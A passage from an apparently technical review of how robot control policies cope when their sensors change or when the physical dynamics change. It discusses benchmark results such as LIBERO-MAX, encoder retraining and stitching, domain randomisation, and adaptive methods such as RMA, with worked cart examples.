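Here H is the number of steps in a run, k is the number of values in a new reading and n is the number of runs. The remaining term, λ, measures how much the average readings vary in the direction that the actions explored least. If the actions never change some part of the reading, λ is zero and no number of runs gives a guarantee. A robot that only pushed a box from left to right would have this problem with the vertical part of its camera image. Coverage also mattered in the experiments, where 50 sequences of 50 steps gave better results for balancing a pole from images than 5 sequences of 500 or 500 sequences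 of 5.

Sun and colleagues first train an encoder, which turns readings into a latent state, and a model that predicts the next latent state and the score. When the sensors change, they freeze the prediction model and train a new encoder, partly by rewarding it for latent states that the frozen model predicts well. This needs a score in the new setting. Mahajan and colleagues compared this method with their own in several environments and found their own more efficient, even though it received no scores.

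Both methods assume that the dynamics have stayed the same and use them to work out what the new sensors are measuring. If the dynamics also changed, the new map may include some of that change, much as a fault in a motor can look like a fault in a sensor. A good match between old and translated readings is therefore weak evidence that the world is unchanged, because the program fitted the map to produce that match. Measuring the camera's position with a ruler avoids this circularity because the result does not depend on how the box slides.

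### Does the new sensor change anything else?

Fitting a sensor can change the system it measures. If an engineer mounts a 300-gram camera on a gripper 0.8 metres from the arm's shoulder, the shoulder motor has to hold about 2.4 N m more when the arm is stretched out. A controller that does not allow for this will let the arm sag. Images from a sharper camera may also take longer to process, so the robot acts on older information. People may leave more room around a vehicle with a conspicuous sensor dome than around one that looks like an ordinary car.

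These effects are less worrying than a hidden weight in a box, because the engineer who fits the sensor knows about the change and can measure most of it, for example by weighing the camera and timing its images. Other people's reactions are harder to predict, and nobody can measure them before the system is in use.

Waymo's driverless taxis are an industrial example of changing sensors. The fifth-generation system, fitted to the Jaguar I-PACE, is usually said to include 29 cameras. The sixth generation, introduced in August 2024, has 13 cameras, 6 radar units and 4 lidar units, which measure distance with laser light. Fewer cameras do not necessarily capture less information. Waymo explained in February 2026 that its new 17-megapixel cameras can cover the surroundings with fewer units than 5- or 8-megapixel cameras could. Lidar and radar also help when a camera's view is limited.

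According to the 2024 announcement, driving experience from the whole fleet, including cars with earlier hardware, carries over to the new hardware. The company said this "drastically reduces" the miles it needs to train and validate its models, and it expected to begin driving without a person behind the wheel in about half the time. It still tested the new hardware at every level, from single components to the complete system, using structured tests, road driving and simulation. By then the sensors had covered thousands of miles on real roads and millions in simulation. Fully autonomous operation began in February 2026, with employees and their guests as the first passengers.

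The company is describing its own product, and it doesn't report how many miles its earlier experience saved. It also doesn't separate knowledge of how traffic moves from knowledge of how traffic looks, so we can't tell how much of the saving came from the world staying the same. But despite a strong commercial reason to reuse its experience, the company tested the complete system again.

When Waymo moved to its sixth-generation system, it changed the vehicle as well as the sensors. The system runs on the Ojai and is designed to suit other vehicles, such as the Hyundai IONIQ 5. Waymo says that it reconfigures the sensors and generalises its AI to meet each vehicle's needs. Cars differ in mass, brakes and steering, so the same command can produce a different movement in the new vehicle, even if traffic behaved as before.

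### Why the robot can still fail in an unchanged world

Suppose that the dynamics really are the same, but that nobody has yet corrected for the new sensor. A cart has to stop on a mark, and x is its distance from the mark. A command u moves the cart by exactly that amount, and the controller always commands a move of 0.8 times the distance it reads, back towards the mark:

x' = x + u

u = −0.8 × reading

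With an accurate sensor, x' = x − 0.8x = 0.2x, so the error shrinks to a fifth at each step. If the new sensor reads 2.6 times too high, then

x' = x − 0.8 × 2.6x = −1.08x

The cart now overshoots every time and stops 8% farther away on the other side. The rule x' = x + u has held exactly throughout, so a model of that rule would have been perfect.

More generally, if the sensor multiplies the true distance by g, each step multiplies the error by 1 − 0.8g, so the error shrinks only when g is between 0 and 2.5.

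| What the sensor reads | Each step multiplies the error by | Error after five steps, starting at 10 cm |
|---|---|---|
| Half the true distance | 0.6 | 0.8 cm |
| The true distance | 0.2 | 0.003 cm |
| Twice the true distance | −0.6 | −0.8 cm |
| 2.6 times the true distance | −1.08 | −14.7 cm |
| The true distance with the wrong sign, as from a mirrored image | 1.8 | 189 cm |

Feedback can tolerate large sensor errors. If the sensor's reading is twice as large as it should be, the cart still reaches the mark, although more slowly. A somewhat larger scale error makes the loop unstable, so a designer who tested only the doubled reading might underestimate how much scale errors matter. Other errors leave the loop stable but make the result wrong. If the sensor always adds 2 cm to its reading, the cart settles 2 cm from the mark.

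Accurate readings can still cause instability if they arrive late. If each reading is one step old, the cart swings around the mark, and the swings shrink by only about 11% per step. If each reading is two steps old, the swings grow.

A growing error also takes the cart to places that are missing from its training data. Suppose the floor is level within 20 cm of the mark and slopes beyond that, and all the data came from the level part. With the sensor that reads 2.6 times the true value, a cart that starts 10 cm from the mark is 21.6 cm away after ten steps. It is now on the slope, where x' = x + u was never true. The floor has not changed, but an engineer who looked only at the model's predictions might think the dynamics had shifted.

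The same thing can happen to a policy that works from images. A wrong reading leads to a wrong action, which puts the robot in an unfamiliar position, where its next action is less reliable. Translating the readings may not fully prevent this. Mahajan and colleagues fit their undo map to data from random actions, but the policy that later uses it may go to places that random actions seldom reach.

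One remedy is to collect training data from the states that the robot itself reaches. Byrd and colleagues do this with an existing method called DAgger. The new policy acts in the changed setting, a teacher labels each state it reaches with the action the teacher would take, and the policy trains on those labels. Their teacher is the policy that uses only scores and past actions, so changes in the images do not affect it. The finished policy needs only the new observations, but the teacher needs an informative score at every step of training. An imperfect policy is also in control during training, so a real vehicle would need someone ready to take over.

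## What happens to robots when only the sensors change

Current robot policies often fail when only their sensors change. Zhang and colleagues used the simulated benchmark LIBERO-MAX to measure how often policies fail and under which changes. They ran each task twice and changed one thing partway through the second run.

### One change in the middle of a task

The benchmark has 8,000 pairs of runs. Of these, 5,600 start from LIBERO-Plus, an earlier benchmark with 10,030 variants of simulated tasks for a robot arm. The variants fall into seven categories, such as camera viewpoint, lighting, sensor noise and the arm's starting pose, and each variation stays in place throughout the run. The other 2,400 pairs start from a similar benchmark, LIBERO-PRO. Zhang and colleagues kept these variations in both runs of a pair, so even the run without an event may have an unusual camera angle. Unusual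 angles were already the hardest category in LIBERO-Plus for several policies, including X-VLA and Fast-WAM.

The change begins when the gripper first comes within 18 cm of a chosen object, and it lasts until the end of the run. Of the fourteen policies, eight are vision-language-action models, one is a hybrid, and five are world-action models, which learn to predict what will happen as well as choose actions.

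Averaged over all eight types of event, success rates fell by 11.0 to 25.7 percentage points, depending on the policy. SmolVLA's rate fell the least, but it had little room to fall because it was only 26.1% without an event. More than half of SmolVLA's successful runs failed when an event was added. MolmoAct2 was the most successful policy both with and without events. Its success rate fell from 80.3% to 66.9%, and it failed about a fifth of the runs it had completed without an event.

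Zhang and colleagues classify two of the eight events as observation changes. In one, the camera shifts, turns and changes its field of view. In the other, random noise covers the image and black blocks hide 8% or 16% of it. Averaged over these two events, the policies' losses ranged from 13.3 to 49.7 points, although the simulated physics stayed the same.

These losses come entirely from the robots' reactions to the camera change. Both runs in a pair are in the same physical state when the camera moves, and the simulator produces the same motion from the same actions. A robot that ignored its camera from then on and repeated the remaining actions of the first run would have succeeded wherever the first run did. Zhang and colleagues did not run this test, but the result follows from how they built the pairs.

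### Moved cameras and moved targets

Other events rearrange the scene. When the target moves, a policy that doesn't change the robot's path will miss. Moving the target was the most damaging event for eleven of the fourteen policies. The table gives the change in success, in percentage points, for six of them.

| Policy | Camera moves | Noise and blocked image | Target moves | Lighting changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
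| MolmoAct2 | −17.9 | −20.6 | −32.0 | +0.6 |
| π0.5 | −23.9 | −22.3 | −34.6 | +0.2 |
| X-VLA | −55.9 | −30.0 | −52.3 | +0.7 |
| HiMem-WAM | +0.9 | −27.5 | −43.7 | +0.1 |
| Fast-WAM | −28.1 | −43.1 | −30.4 | −3.6 |
| DiT4DiT | −31.5 | −67.9 | −34.7 | −7.6 |

Sensor noise reduced Fast-WAM's success rate from 43.4% to 0.3%, even though the scene itself was unchanged. The success rate fell less when the target moved, and less still (24.5 points) when the place where the robot had to put the object moved.

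Moving the target changes the state but not the rule for what happens next. The same is true of the benchmark's other physical events, which move the destination or add clutter or an obstacle. Losses from these events therefore give no evidence about how robots perform under a dynamics shift. Moving the target or destination, which Zhang and colleagues call a geometry change, lowered performance by 21.2 to 52.4 points.

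Observation shifts also vary widely in severity, so a policy that copes with new lighting may still fail when someone bumps the camera. New lighting alters the image without moving anything, and it never lowered a policy's score by more than 7.6 points. Recolouring the image lowered the scores of thirteen policies by at most 5.5 points but lowered DiT4DiT's by 24.4.

### Moving the camera before the start

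When a camera moves mid-task, a robot could fail because the change is sudden or because the new view is difficult. To find out which, Zhang and colleagues ran three policies on all 1,000 camera cases under three conditions. The table shows the percentage of successful runs.

| Policy | Camera never moves | Moved before the start | Moved mid-task |
|---|---|---|---|
| X-VLA | 68.2 | 1.3 | 12.4 |
| π0.5 | 79.5 | 51.3 | 55.3 |
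| HiMem-WAM | 72.5 | 68.8 | 72.6 |

All three policies did worse when the camera had moved before the start than when it moved mid-task, so the suddenness of the change was not the main problem. A robot that starts with the familiar view can make progress before the view changes, and X-VLA seems to have depended on this. In 106 cases, it succeeded when the camera never moved and when it moved mid-task, but failed when the camera had moved before the start. In 74 of those failures, the gripper never came within 18 cm of the object.

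This comparison varies more than the timing of the change, because a robot whose camera moves mid-task also spends less of the run with the new view. The sudden change also did some harm. In 84 cases, a policy succeeded with the camera fixed in either place but failed when the camera moved from one to the other during the run. Actions chosen before the move but not yet carried out can explain only some of these failures, because in 13 cases the robot had none left.

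Smaller shifts also lowered the success rate. When Zhang and colleagues reduced the camera's movement to a quarter of its original size, X-VLA succeeded in 36.0% of runs when they moved the camera before the start and 51.7% when they moved it mid-task. An engineer might overlook a shift of that size when reinstalling a camera.

The control did not include Fast-WAM or sensor noise. But LIBERO-PRO has a category with noise and glare from the start, and Fast-WAM completed none of the 240 cases in that category, with or without a later event. Fast-WAM therefore seems to fail under noise even when the noise isn't sudden. This may be because it learned from clean demonstrations, but Zhang and colleagues did not test that.

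More frequent observation did not solve the problem either. Zhang and colleagues varied how many actions four of the policies took between observations. In all 18 settings, the success rate over the full mix of events was 11.1 to 23.0 points lower than the success rate without an event. X-VLA did worst when it took observations most often.

### Was the information still in the images?

A robot might fail because the new images no longer show what it needs, which would make the second premise of the argument for a fixed world false. It might also fail because it can't interpret the new images even though they show what it needs, which concerns the third premise.

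When a camera is moved, the main problem seems to be that the policy misinterprets the new view. In the same 1,000 cases, X-VLA's success rate fell by 55.9 points, while HiMem-WAM succeeded about as often as it did before the move. Most of the new views must therefore have contained enough information for some policy to finish the task. The comparison isn't exact, because the policies differ in their training and HiMem-WAM also keeps a memory of the task so far, but X-VLA's drop is still weak evidence that the new views lacked the necessary information.

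Noise is a harder case, since a black block hides part of the scene. Zhang and colleagues tried a simple repair on 300 noise cases with X-VLA. When a program detected a damaged image, it filled in the black areas from the surrounding pixels and smoothed out the noise before passing the image to the unchanged policy. After the noise began, the policy's success rate was 47.7% with the repair and 40.7% without it, compared with about 67% in runs without the noise.

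The program had only the damaged images, so it could not add information about the scene. The gain therefore shows that those images contained useful information that X-VLA had not been using. We can't say whether the remaining gap of 19.3 points comes from missing information or from poor use of what was there. Every policy lost at least 17.3 points under noise, so some information they needed may well have been missing.

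All these results come from simulation. Automatic checks confirmed that objects were visible and within the workspace, but Zhang and colleagues had not finished a human check that every altered task could still be completed.

### Training a new encoder for the old dynamics

If the new sensors still capture the information the robot needs, the most direct remedy is to replace the encoder and keep everything after it.

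1. At design time, engineers train an encoder, a model of how the latent state changes, and a policy that acts on the latent state.
2. After the sensors change, they freeze the latent dynamics and the policy.
3. The robot moves about with the new sensors and records each reading, the action it took and the next reading.
4. The engineers train a new encoder on these records. For each one, the frozen dynamics model starts from the encoder's latent state for the first reading and predicts the result of the action. Training adjusts the encoder until that prediction matches its latent state for the next reading.
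5. They connect the new encoder to the old policy.

Step 4 can work because an encoder that represents the scene incorrectly usually produces latent states that change in ways the old model does not predict.

Wang, Bhatt and colleagues (2024), in *Cross-Embodiment Robot Manipulation Skill Transfer using Latent Space Alignment*, did this without the score that Sun and colleagues needed. If z and z' are the new encoder's latent states for two successive readings and a is the action between them, their dynamics loss is the average over all recorded steps of

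‖T(z, a) − z'‖² + ‖R(z, z') − a‖²

T is the frozen model that predicts the next latent state. R is a frozen model that infers the action from two successive latent states. When the new robot has different joints or commands, a second encoder translates its actions as well.

The method adds two further losses. For the adversarial loss, another network learns to distinguish new latent states and actions from old ones, while the encoder learns to make them indistinguishable. The cycle loss penalizes differences between a reading and the result of translating it into the other robot's format and back.

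One experiment changed only the sensor readings. A simulated arm had learned to reach a point using the position of its gripper, then received seven joint angles instead. The joint angles determine the gripper's position, so the second premise held. With all three losses, the new encoder located the gripper with an average error of 0.7 cm, and the old policy scored 163, compared with 172 for a policy trained directly on joint angles. Without the dynamics loss, the error rose to 4.7 cm and the score fell to 41. An earlier method that used the dynamics but no cycle loss had an error of 3.9 cm and scored 53.

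The dynamics loss clearly helped, although Wang and colleagues didn't test it alone. They also had plenty of data, with 10,000 random sequences of 200 steps for each simulated robot. At ten steps per second, a real arm would need more than 55 hours to collect that much. Joint angles are also much cleaner than camera images.

### When more than one encoder fits

An encoder can satisfy the old dynamics perfectly and still be wrong. In the previous section's cart example, x is the distance from a mark, and a command u moves the cart so that x' = x + u. The frozen latent model has learned the same rule, z' = z + u. An engineer then replaces the sensor and trains a new encoder to fit that rule.

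| New encoder | Does it fit the old dynamics? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| z = x | Yes | The cart stops on the mark |
| z = x + 2 cm | Yes | The cart stops 2 cm from the mark |
| z = −x, commands unchanged | No, each prediction is wrong by 2u | Training rejects it |
| z = −x, commands also reversed | Yes | The cart goes to the mirror image of its target |

The second encoder fits because the rule is the same everywhere on the track. If both latent positions are 2 cm too high, the difference between them is still u. The backward model R doesn't help detect the offset, since it infers the command from the same difference.

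The mirrored encoder fails as long as the commands keep their meaning, because the cart appears to move left when told to move right. If training can also relabel the commands, the two reversals cancel. The double reversal does no harm when the target is at the centre, but a robot told to deliver a box to the right-hand bin would go to the left-hand one. When only the sensors changed, engineers can prevent it by keeping the action translation fixed, as Wang and colleagues did in the experiment with joint angles.

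More generally, suppose g is a way of rearranging the latent states for which

T(g(z), a) = g(T(z, a)) for every recorded state and action

If an encoder φ fits the old dynamics and g is a symmetry of those dynamics, then g applied to φ fits them too. Encoders related by such symmetries all have the same dynamics loss, so the loss can't be used to choose between them. It therefore provides less information about where things are when the dynamics have more symmetries.

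The equation has to hold only for the data the robot recorded, so limited data leave more room for error. If the arm never touches the box in those data, the box never moves. An encoder that locates the gripper correctly but puts the box on the wrong side of the table would still satisfy the equation. It would fail only when the gripper touched the box, or reached the spot where the encoder had placed it and met empty space.

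In a more extreme error, the encoder maps every sensor reading to the same latent state. Suppose the old model learned that a box on the floor stays there whatever the arm does. An encoder that always outputs the latent state for "box on the floor" then makes the first term of the loss zero. The second term rules this out, because different actions can't be inferred from identical pairs of latent states.

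The adversarial loss can rule out the 2 cm error if the cart visits the same range of positions before and after the change, since shifted latent states would fall outside the old range. But it can't rule out the mirrored solution if the cart spends equal time on both sides of the mark. A few readings from known positions would rule out both errors.

### Stitching encoders together

Encoders trained separately seem to arrange the same information differently. *Perception Stitching* (Jian, Lee and colleagues, 2024) compared encoders from policies that had learned the same task with different cameras. Their latent states had similar shapes but were approximately rotated relative to each other, so a policy trained on one encoder's latent states can't be expected to work with the other's.

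One solution is to describe each image by its similarity to 256 reference images. Similarity here is the cosine of the angle between the image's latent state and the reference's. These cosines do not change if all the latent states rotate or flip together, so encoders that arrange their latent states differently can give nearly the same description.

The reference images for the two cameras have to show matching situations. Jian and colleagues got them by recording the robot with one camera and then replaying the same movements in front of the other. This works only if the same movements lead to the same results, so the method relies on stable dynamics even though it has no dynamics model.

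The researchers could then join an encoder from one policy to the rest of another and use the result without further training. In simulation, they tested seven kinds of visual change, including a masked lens, blur, a fisheye effect and a new camera position. The average success rate was 97.4% for pushing a cube, 91.1% for stacking cubes and 60.1% for opening a door. Encoders joined without the shared description achieved 33.0%, 7.4% and 3.6% on the same tasks.

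On a real arm, with 20 attempts per task, the stitched policies succeeded in 100% of attempts at reaching, 85% at pushing, 80% at lifting and 45% at stacking. Without the shared description, every attempt failed. This is good evidence that much of the difficulty lies in connecting the parts, since each encoder had already learned to read its own camera. For the same reason, stitching doesn't help with a new camera until someone has trained a policy with it.

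### Using matched pictures

Pairs of pictures of the same situation also remove the ambiguity of mirrored and shifted encoders, because each picture comes with the latent state it should produce. *UniLatent* (2026) describes a method that generates these pairs in simulation. It places two different robot arms with their grippers in the same position, renders both from the same camera and trains one encoder to match the latent states of another, frozen encoder.

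In this work, the camera stays in place and the robot's body changes. The arms look different and hide different parts of the scene, which is an observation shift. They also have different joints and grippers, so the same command may move an object differently. The policy is also new, trained on the original arm's demonstrations after the encoders are matched. The results don't isolate a change of sensors, and a failure could come from the changed body.

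Even with that caution, matching can help substantially. Policies that succeeded in 80% to 97% of simulated runs on the original arm succeeded in at most 5% when transferred directly to another arm. With matched encoders, they succeeded in 76.0% of runs on average, compared with 44.5% for a method that redraws the images to show the new arm. In tests on real robots, *UniLatent* added ten demonstrations per task on the new arm and succeeded in 27 of 30 runs. A policy trained on those demonstrations alone succeeded in 11.

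### Training on many views in advance

All of the methods above need data from the new sensor. A designer who can't wait for that data can train the encoder on many different views before deployment. Yang, Finn and Sadigh (2025), in *Invariance Co-training for Robot Visual Generalization*, did this with still images, which are much easier to collect than robot demonstrations.

The researchers photographed or rendered each scene from several viewpoints, with different lighting and clutter. The encoder learned to give different images of the same situation similar latent states, and images of different situations dissimilar ones. It also learned to estimate how the camera had moved between two images and where the important objects were. At the same time, the policy learned from ordinary demonstrations.

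Many of the images came from a graphics program that did not simulate physics. They contained no actions, so the robot could not learn from them how a box slides, but training on them still made it more reliable. This supports the idea that a robot can learn the observation map separately from the transition dynamics.

In real-world tests, average success was about 40% higher than with plain imitation of the demonstrations, and 18% higher than with images from generative models. Those models produced convincing new views for rotations of around 30° but failed on larger ones.

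Viewpoint was probably the hardest kind of variation to cover. With ten variations of each situation, success under new viewpoints rose from 27% with 100 training environments to 43% with 10,000. Doubling the variations to 20 raised it only to 48%. A designer who knows where the new camera will go may do better to collect images from there than to add more training environments.

### Using the score as a bridge

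Byrd and colleagues' policies avoid the observation map altogether because they receive only past actions and scores. In simulation, these policies achieved 95% of the performance of a policy that knew the full state when moving a point to a target, 66% when balancing a pole and 70% when driving a car around a track.

They then worked unchanged with very different images. The policy from a flat, top-down racing game drove the same track in a three-dimensional version. It also steered a simulated mobile robot through scans of two real buildings. Byrd and colleagues then used the racing policy to teach a new policy that did see the three-dimensional images, which reached near-optimal performance in 70,000 steps.

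In the buildings, the program calculated the score from the robot's position and direction relative to a planned route, and Byrd and colleagues assumed that a real robot could determine these. A robot with that information already has a working sensor for the part of the state that matters most. The method then transfers a skill from one sensor to another, and the first sensor guarantees the second premise.

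Byrd and colleagues also tested whether a robot could estimate the score from the new images. For balancing a pole, they gave two programs 100,000 labelled images. One learned to estimate the full state for an ordinary policy, whose performance was 189, no better than random actions. The other learned to estimate only the score, a single number, which was much easier. The score-based policy reached 736 with these estimates, compared with 836 when it received the true score. Labelling the images still required knowing the true score for each one, and they have not yet tried any of this on a physical robot.

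### How far the second and third premises hold

The second premise, that the new sensors capture enough information for the task, held for most of the moved cameras in LIBERO-MAX. It is less certain for sensors that lose part of the scene. A robot's failure rate can't show whether the premise holds, because X-VLA failed in many scenes that HiMem-WAM could still handle. A designer can test the premise more directly by training a new policy on the new readings alone. If that policy succeeds, the readings contain enough information, but a failure could still be due to the training.

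The third premise is that someone can calibrate the new observation map or the robot can learn it. Only a weaker version of this is true, and it isn't enough to support the argument. The old dynamics narrow down the possible encoders, but symmetry and limited data can leave several that fit. Engineers then have to choose among them using some other link between old and new readings, such as replayed movements, matched pictures or a known score. This is often practical for a replaced camera, because they can photograph the box in a few known positions.

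These repairs also take time. The adversarial training, the replayed movements and the 70,000 practice steps all happen between periods of use. If someone knocks the camera while the arm is reaching, the arm has only the encoder it started with. It can finish the task if that encoder already works with the new view, as HiMem-WAM's usually did, while X-VLA finished about one run in eight.

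## What happens to robots when the dynamics change

A robot can have a clear, familiar view of its task and still fail because objects no longer move as they did during training. In box-pushing tests by Suliga and colleagues, the success rate fell from 86.7% to 0% when a hidden weight shifted the box's centre of mass, and to 3.3% when a cloth made the friction uneven.

### A hidden weight and a cloth

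Each of these figures comes from 30 runs on the real robot. Successes fell from 26 to none with the weight and to one with the cloth. To succeed, the robot had to push at least half of the box across a marker while keeping the box within about 25° of its starting orientation. The 3 cm offset in the earlier box calculation would have turned the box past that limit in a single push.

The controller's world model had learned from boxes that move straight ahead when pushed forward, so it presumably gave high ratings to pushes that now turned the box. Methods without a world model can fail too. In simulation, Suliga and colleagues also tested Diffusion Policy, which imitates demonstrations without making predictions about the box. Its success rate fell from 96.0% to 0% when the box's centre of mass shifted.

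The weight is a better test of changed dynamics than the cloth, because the cloth was visible and so changed the images as well as the friction. The cloth's appearance probably caused little of the drop in performance. When the researchers later changed the table, marker, background or box colour in simulation, an adapted model still succeeded in 54% to 84% of runs, compared with 72% in the original scene.

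### Two corrections and a loss

To repair the model, Suliga and colleagues left all its original weights alone and added two small sets of trainable parts.

The first set works inside the network that predicts the next image's latent state. That network has a separate branch for each camera, and each branch has 24 processing blocks. The researchers inserted two small modules per block, 96 in all. A module takes the numbers h passing through that point and adds an adjustment:

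h' = h + A(h)

The second correction works on the finished prediction. Another small network, R, takes the predicted numbers ẑ for each image patch and adjusts them in the same way:

z̃ = ẑ + R(ẑ)

R receives neither the action nor the previous image, so it can't identify which push led to a prediction. Both adjustments start at zero, so the corrected model initially behaves exactly like the original. Together they add 29.2 million trainable parameters, about 4.5% of the frozen predictor's size.

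The training signal comes from the robot's own attempts. After each push, the frozen encoder turns the new images into latent states z, and the loss is the total absolute difference between these and the corrected predictions:

loss = Σ |z̃ − z|, summed over every number and both cameras

This requires no score and no measurement of the weight or friction. After each of three episodes, the researchers trained the inner modules for 25 steps, froze them, then trained the outer network for 25 steps. The three episodes on the real robot supplied only 24 frames.

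| Method | Simulation, moved centre of mass | Real robot, moved centre of mass | Real robot, cloth |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 0% | 0% | 3.3% |
| Retraining all the predictor's weights | 28.0% | 20.0% | 100% |
| LoRA, a compact way to adjust existing weights | 32.7% | 30.0% | 66.7% |
| Both corrections, trained together | 44.0% | 80.0% | 90.0% |
| Both corrections, trained in turn | 56.7% | 90.0% | 100% |

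The evidence for using two corrections comes from the hidden-weight test, since ordinary retraining also solved the cloth test. In simulation, the best inner correction alone reached 32.7% and the best outer correction alone reached 24.0%. With only an inner correction, the robot often moved in the right direction but unsteadily, while with only an outer one it moved more consistently but sometimes in the wrong direction.

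### Better predictions without better control

As a check, Suliga and colleagues trained a second adapter the same way on the ordinary box. On 306 held-out episodes, it accounted for 95.3% of the error reduction in the side view and 71.7% in the wrist view. But it succeeded in 6% of runs with the shifted centre of mass, compared with 72% for the adapter trained on the shifted box. Each adapter was trained once and tested in 50 simulated runs, but the difference in success rates is too large to be explained by chance variation among the runs.

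Most of the measured improvement therefore had nothing to do with the weight. The original model made general errors in this scene, and either adapter could reduce them. The part of the improvement that mattered for control was small by comparison, possibly because the loss counts every image patch equally, although the box covers only some of them. Suliga and colleagues did not identify the mechanism. An engineer who monitored only the prediction error might have approved an adapter that fails 94% of the time.

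Adaptation also made the model worse at its original task. With the ordinary box, the adapted model succeeded in 54% of runs, compared with 85.3% before adaptation. If the next box has no hidden weight, the robot would do better with the correction switched off, but it would need some way to detect the difference. The correction also didn't transfer between simulation and reality. An adapter trained in simulation never succeeded on the real robot, and one trained on the real robot succeeded in at most 10% of simulated runs.

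### Which changes matter

Other policies are vulnerable to hidden physical changes too. *RoboAda* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026), which shares its lead authors with LIBERO-MAX, tested five trained policies under eleven changes that the camera can't show. These included weakening joints, delaying commands by six steps, scaling every command down to 30% or 50%, and pulling down on the gripper whenever it held an object. Average success over the eleven changes was 27.8%.

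But some large changes did no harm. In a pilot test, a policy succeeded just as often when every object was made 20 times heavier and friction was cut to a tenth. The simulated objects weigh a median of 23 grams, so even at 20 times that weight they were light for the arm. When objects were 100 times their original mass, the success rate of one policy, Cosmos Policy, fell from 98.8% to 58.0%. It still completed 89% of one group of tasks, but only 46% of a group in which every task involves lifting an object into a basket. How much change is tolerable therefore depends on the robot's strength as well as the task.

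*SPACE* (2026) describes a similar failure at one step of a task. The robot used a policy that outputs control commands directly. When the box was heavier than in training, the robot grasped it but never lifted it.

Robot designers have three main ways to handle changes in dynamics. They can train over a range of conditions, estimate the current condition from recent movements, or correct the model with data collected after the change. Each method allows part of the dynamics to vary but relies on something else staying fixed.

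### Training over a range of conditions

In domain randomisation, each simulated training run uses different physical parameters θ, such as mass and friction. Training then searches for the single policy with the best average score:

maximise Σ P(θ) × score(policy, θ), summed over all values of θ

Peng, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2017), in *Sim-to-Real Transfer of Robotic Control with Dynamics Randomization*, used dynamics randomization to teach a robot arm to push an object to a target. They trained the policy entirely in simulation, and it performed about as well on a real robot.

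The method assumes that the simulator has the right equations and that the designer has chosen the right parameters to vary. The designer also has to choose a range for each parameter, and a wider range is not always better. Suppose a command u moves a box by θu, and a policy always commands u = −kx, where x is the box's distance from the mark. Each step then multiplies x by 1 − θk. For simplicity, assume the designer chooses the k that performs best in the worst case over the training range, rather than best on average.

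| Training range for θ | Best k | Multiplier when θ = 1 | When θ = 4 | When θ = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 to 1.2 | 1 | 0 | −3 | −4 |
| 0.5 to 4 | 0.44 | 0.56 | −0.78 | −1.22 |

The narrow-range policy reaches the mark in one step under normal conditions but overshoots badly when the box moves four times as far as expected. The wide-range policy can handle that change, but even under normal conditions it leaves more than half of the error after each step. It still becomes unstable when θ reaches 5.

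In *Beyond Domain Randomization*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) found the same trade-off with a two-legged robot that weighs about 19 kg. They trained one policy with loads from −1 to 3 kg (a negative load means the robot is lighter than its specification). When they tested this policy with a 15 kg load in a different simulator, the robot soon collapsed backwards and completed only 3.3% of its test segments. A second policy, trained with loads of up to 20 kg, kept the robot stable by making it crouch so low that it walked on its knees.

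Dai and colleagues scored the second policy at 0% because the task required upright walking. The score is weak evidence about balance, but it shows how a policy can handle a wide range of conditions by moving in a way that works badly in the one it actually encounters.

### A condition that nobody varied

A designer can randomise only what they think might vary. Bora (2026), in *Beyond Reward Hacking*, trained a walking policy for a simulated 1.91-metre humanoid. The policy controlled the legs and waist, while separate drives held the arms in position. When one arm was later held out to the side, its weight put a steady sideways load on a hip joint that walking already loads heavily, and the robot fell. Its measured tilt grew from 0.24 to 0.97 in two seconds.

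Gravity and the mechanics of the body were the same as before. But the policy did not control the arms, so they were part of its environment in Sutton and Barto's sense, and their pose never varied in the training data. In those data, "this hip movement keeps the robot upright" was always true, and nothing distinguished the designer's choice to fix the arms from a law of physics.

Bora's remedy was to move the arms through rest poses, random poses and sequences at various speeds during training, and to let the policy observe the arms' positions and velocities. The policy doesn't receive the commands that produce the movement, so it makes no difference whether a script or a human operator moves the arms. After a later stage of training added fast arm sequences, the peak tilt during the fastest one fell from 0.34 to 0.21. These results come from one simulated robot and a single training seed,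 so they show that the problem can occur but not how common it is.

Because the robot observes its arm positions, it can lean one way when the left arm is out and the other way when the right arm is. Moving the arms in training without observing them would have been ordinary domain randomisation, and the robot would have learned a single way of walking for all arm positions. It can't adapt like this to hidden parameters such as friction or the mass of a load.

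### Estimating the condition from recent movements

A robot can often infer such a parameter from the difference between what it commanded and what happened. *RMA* (Rapid Motor Adaptation), by Kumar, Fu and colleagues (2021), is the best-known system of this kind for a four-legged robot. Its training has two phases, both in simulation.

1. The simulator supplies 17 true values, including payload, friction and the strength of each motor. One network compresses them into 8 numbers, z, and the policy learns to walk using z and the robot's current state.
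2. A second network learns to estimate z from the last half second of states and actions.

On the real robot, the true values aren't available, so the policy uses the second network's estimate of z, which it receives ten times a second. Two combinations of mass and motor strength that call for the same movements can share a z, so the estimate doesn't have to recover the physical parameters. Estimating z seems to have helped, because a version that estimated the 17 values directly succeeded in 56.5% of simulated runs, compared with 73.5% for RMA. A policy trained by domain randomisation alone reached 62.4%, and one that received the true z reached 76.2%.

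Kumar and colleagues wrote that training should cover the situations the robot will meet. Their simulated payloads went up to 6 kg, but the real robot carried up to 12 kg, which equals its own weight, with a high success rate over five trials per load. It also descended stairs on a hiking trail in 70% of attempts, though it had never trained on stairs. A robot can therefore sometimes work outside its training range, but nobody could have predicted from the range alone that it would carry 12 kg successfully.

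In RMA, the set of conditions that z can represent comes from the simulator. Xing, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Robot Policy Learning via Variational Neural Dynamics*, learn it from real flights instead. Their model of a small four-rotor drone predicts the next state as

s' = f(s, a) + D(s, a, z)

Here f is the standard physics of a rigid body in still air, and D is a learned correction for everything else. A recurrent network computes z, a vector of 12 numbers, from the last 0.4 seconds of flight data.

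The network learns without being given the wind direction. During training, it must use a single z to predict many transitions from the same stretch of flight, so z is more useful if it captures a gust direction that persists throughout the stretch, which helps with all those predictions, than a detail of one moment. In simulation, the values of z clustered by wind direction and strength.

A further training term makes the z values as a whole resemble draws from a standard normal distribution, so the researchers can generate new conditions by drawing z at random. They hold each draw fixed for one simulated flight and train the policy on thousands of these flights. In effect, this is domain randomisation over a range learned from experience.

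When the wind switched to a direction the system had already encountered, the real drone returned to its normal accuracy in about one second, compared with about five seconds for a method that fits a new correction after each change. With large disturbances, the system's average hovering error was 3.6 cm, compared with 10.5 cm for the refitting method and 64.1 cm for a version of RMA.

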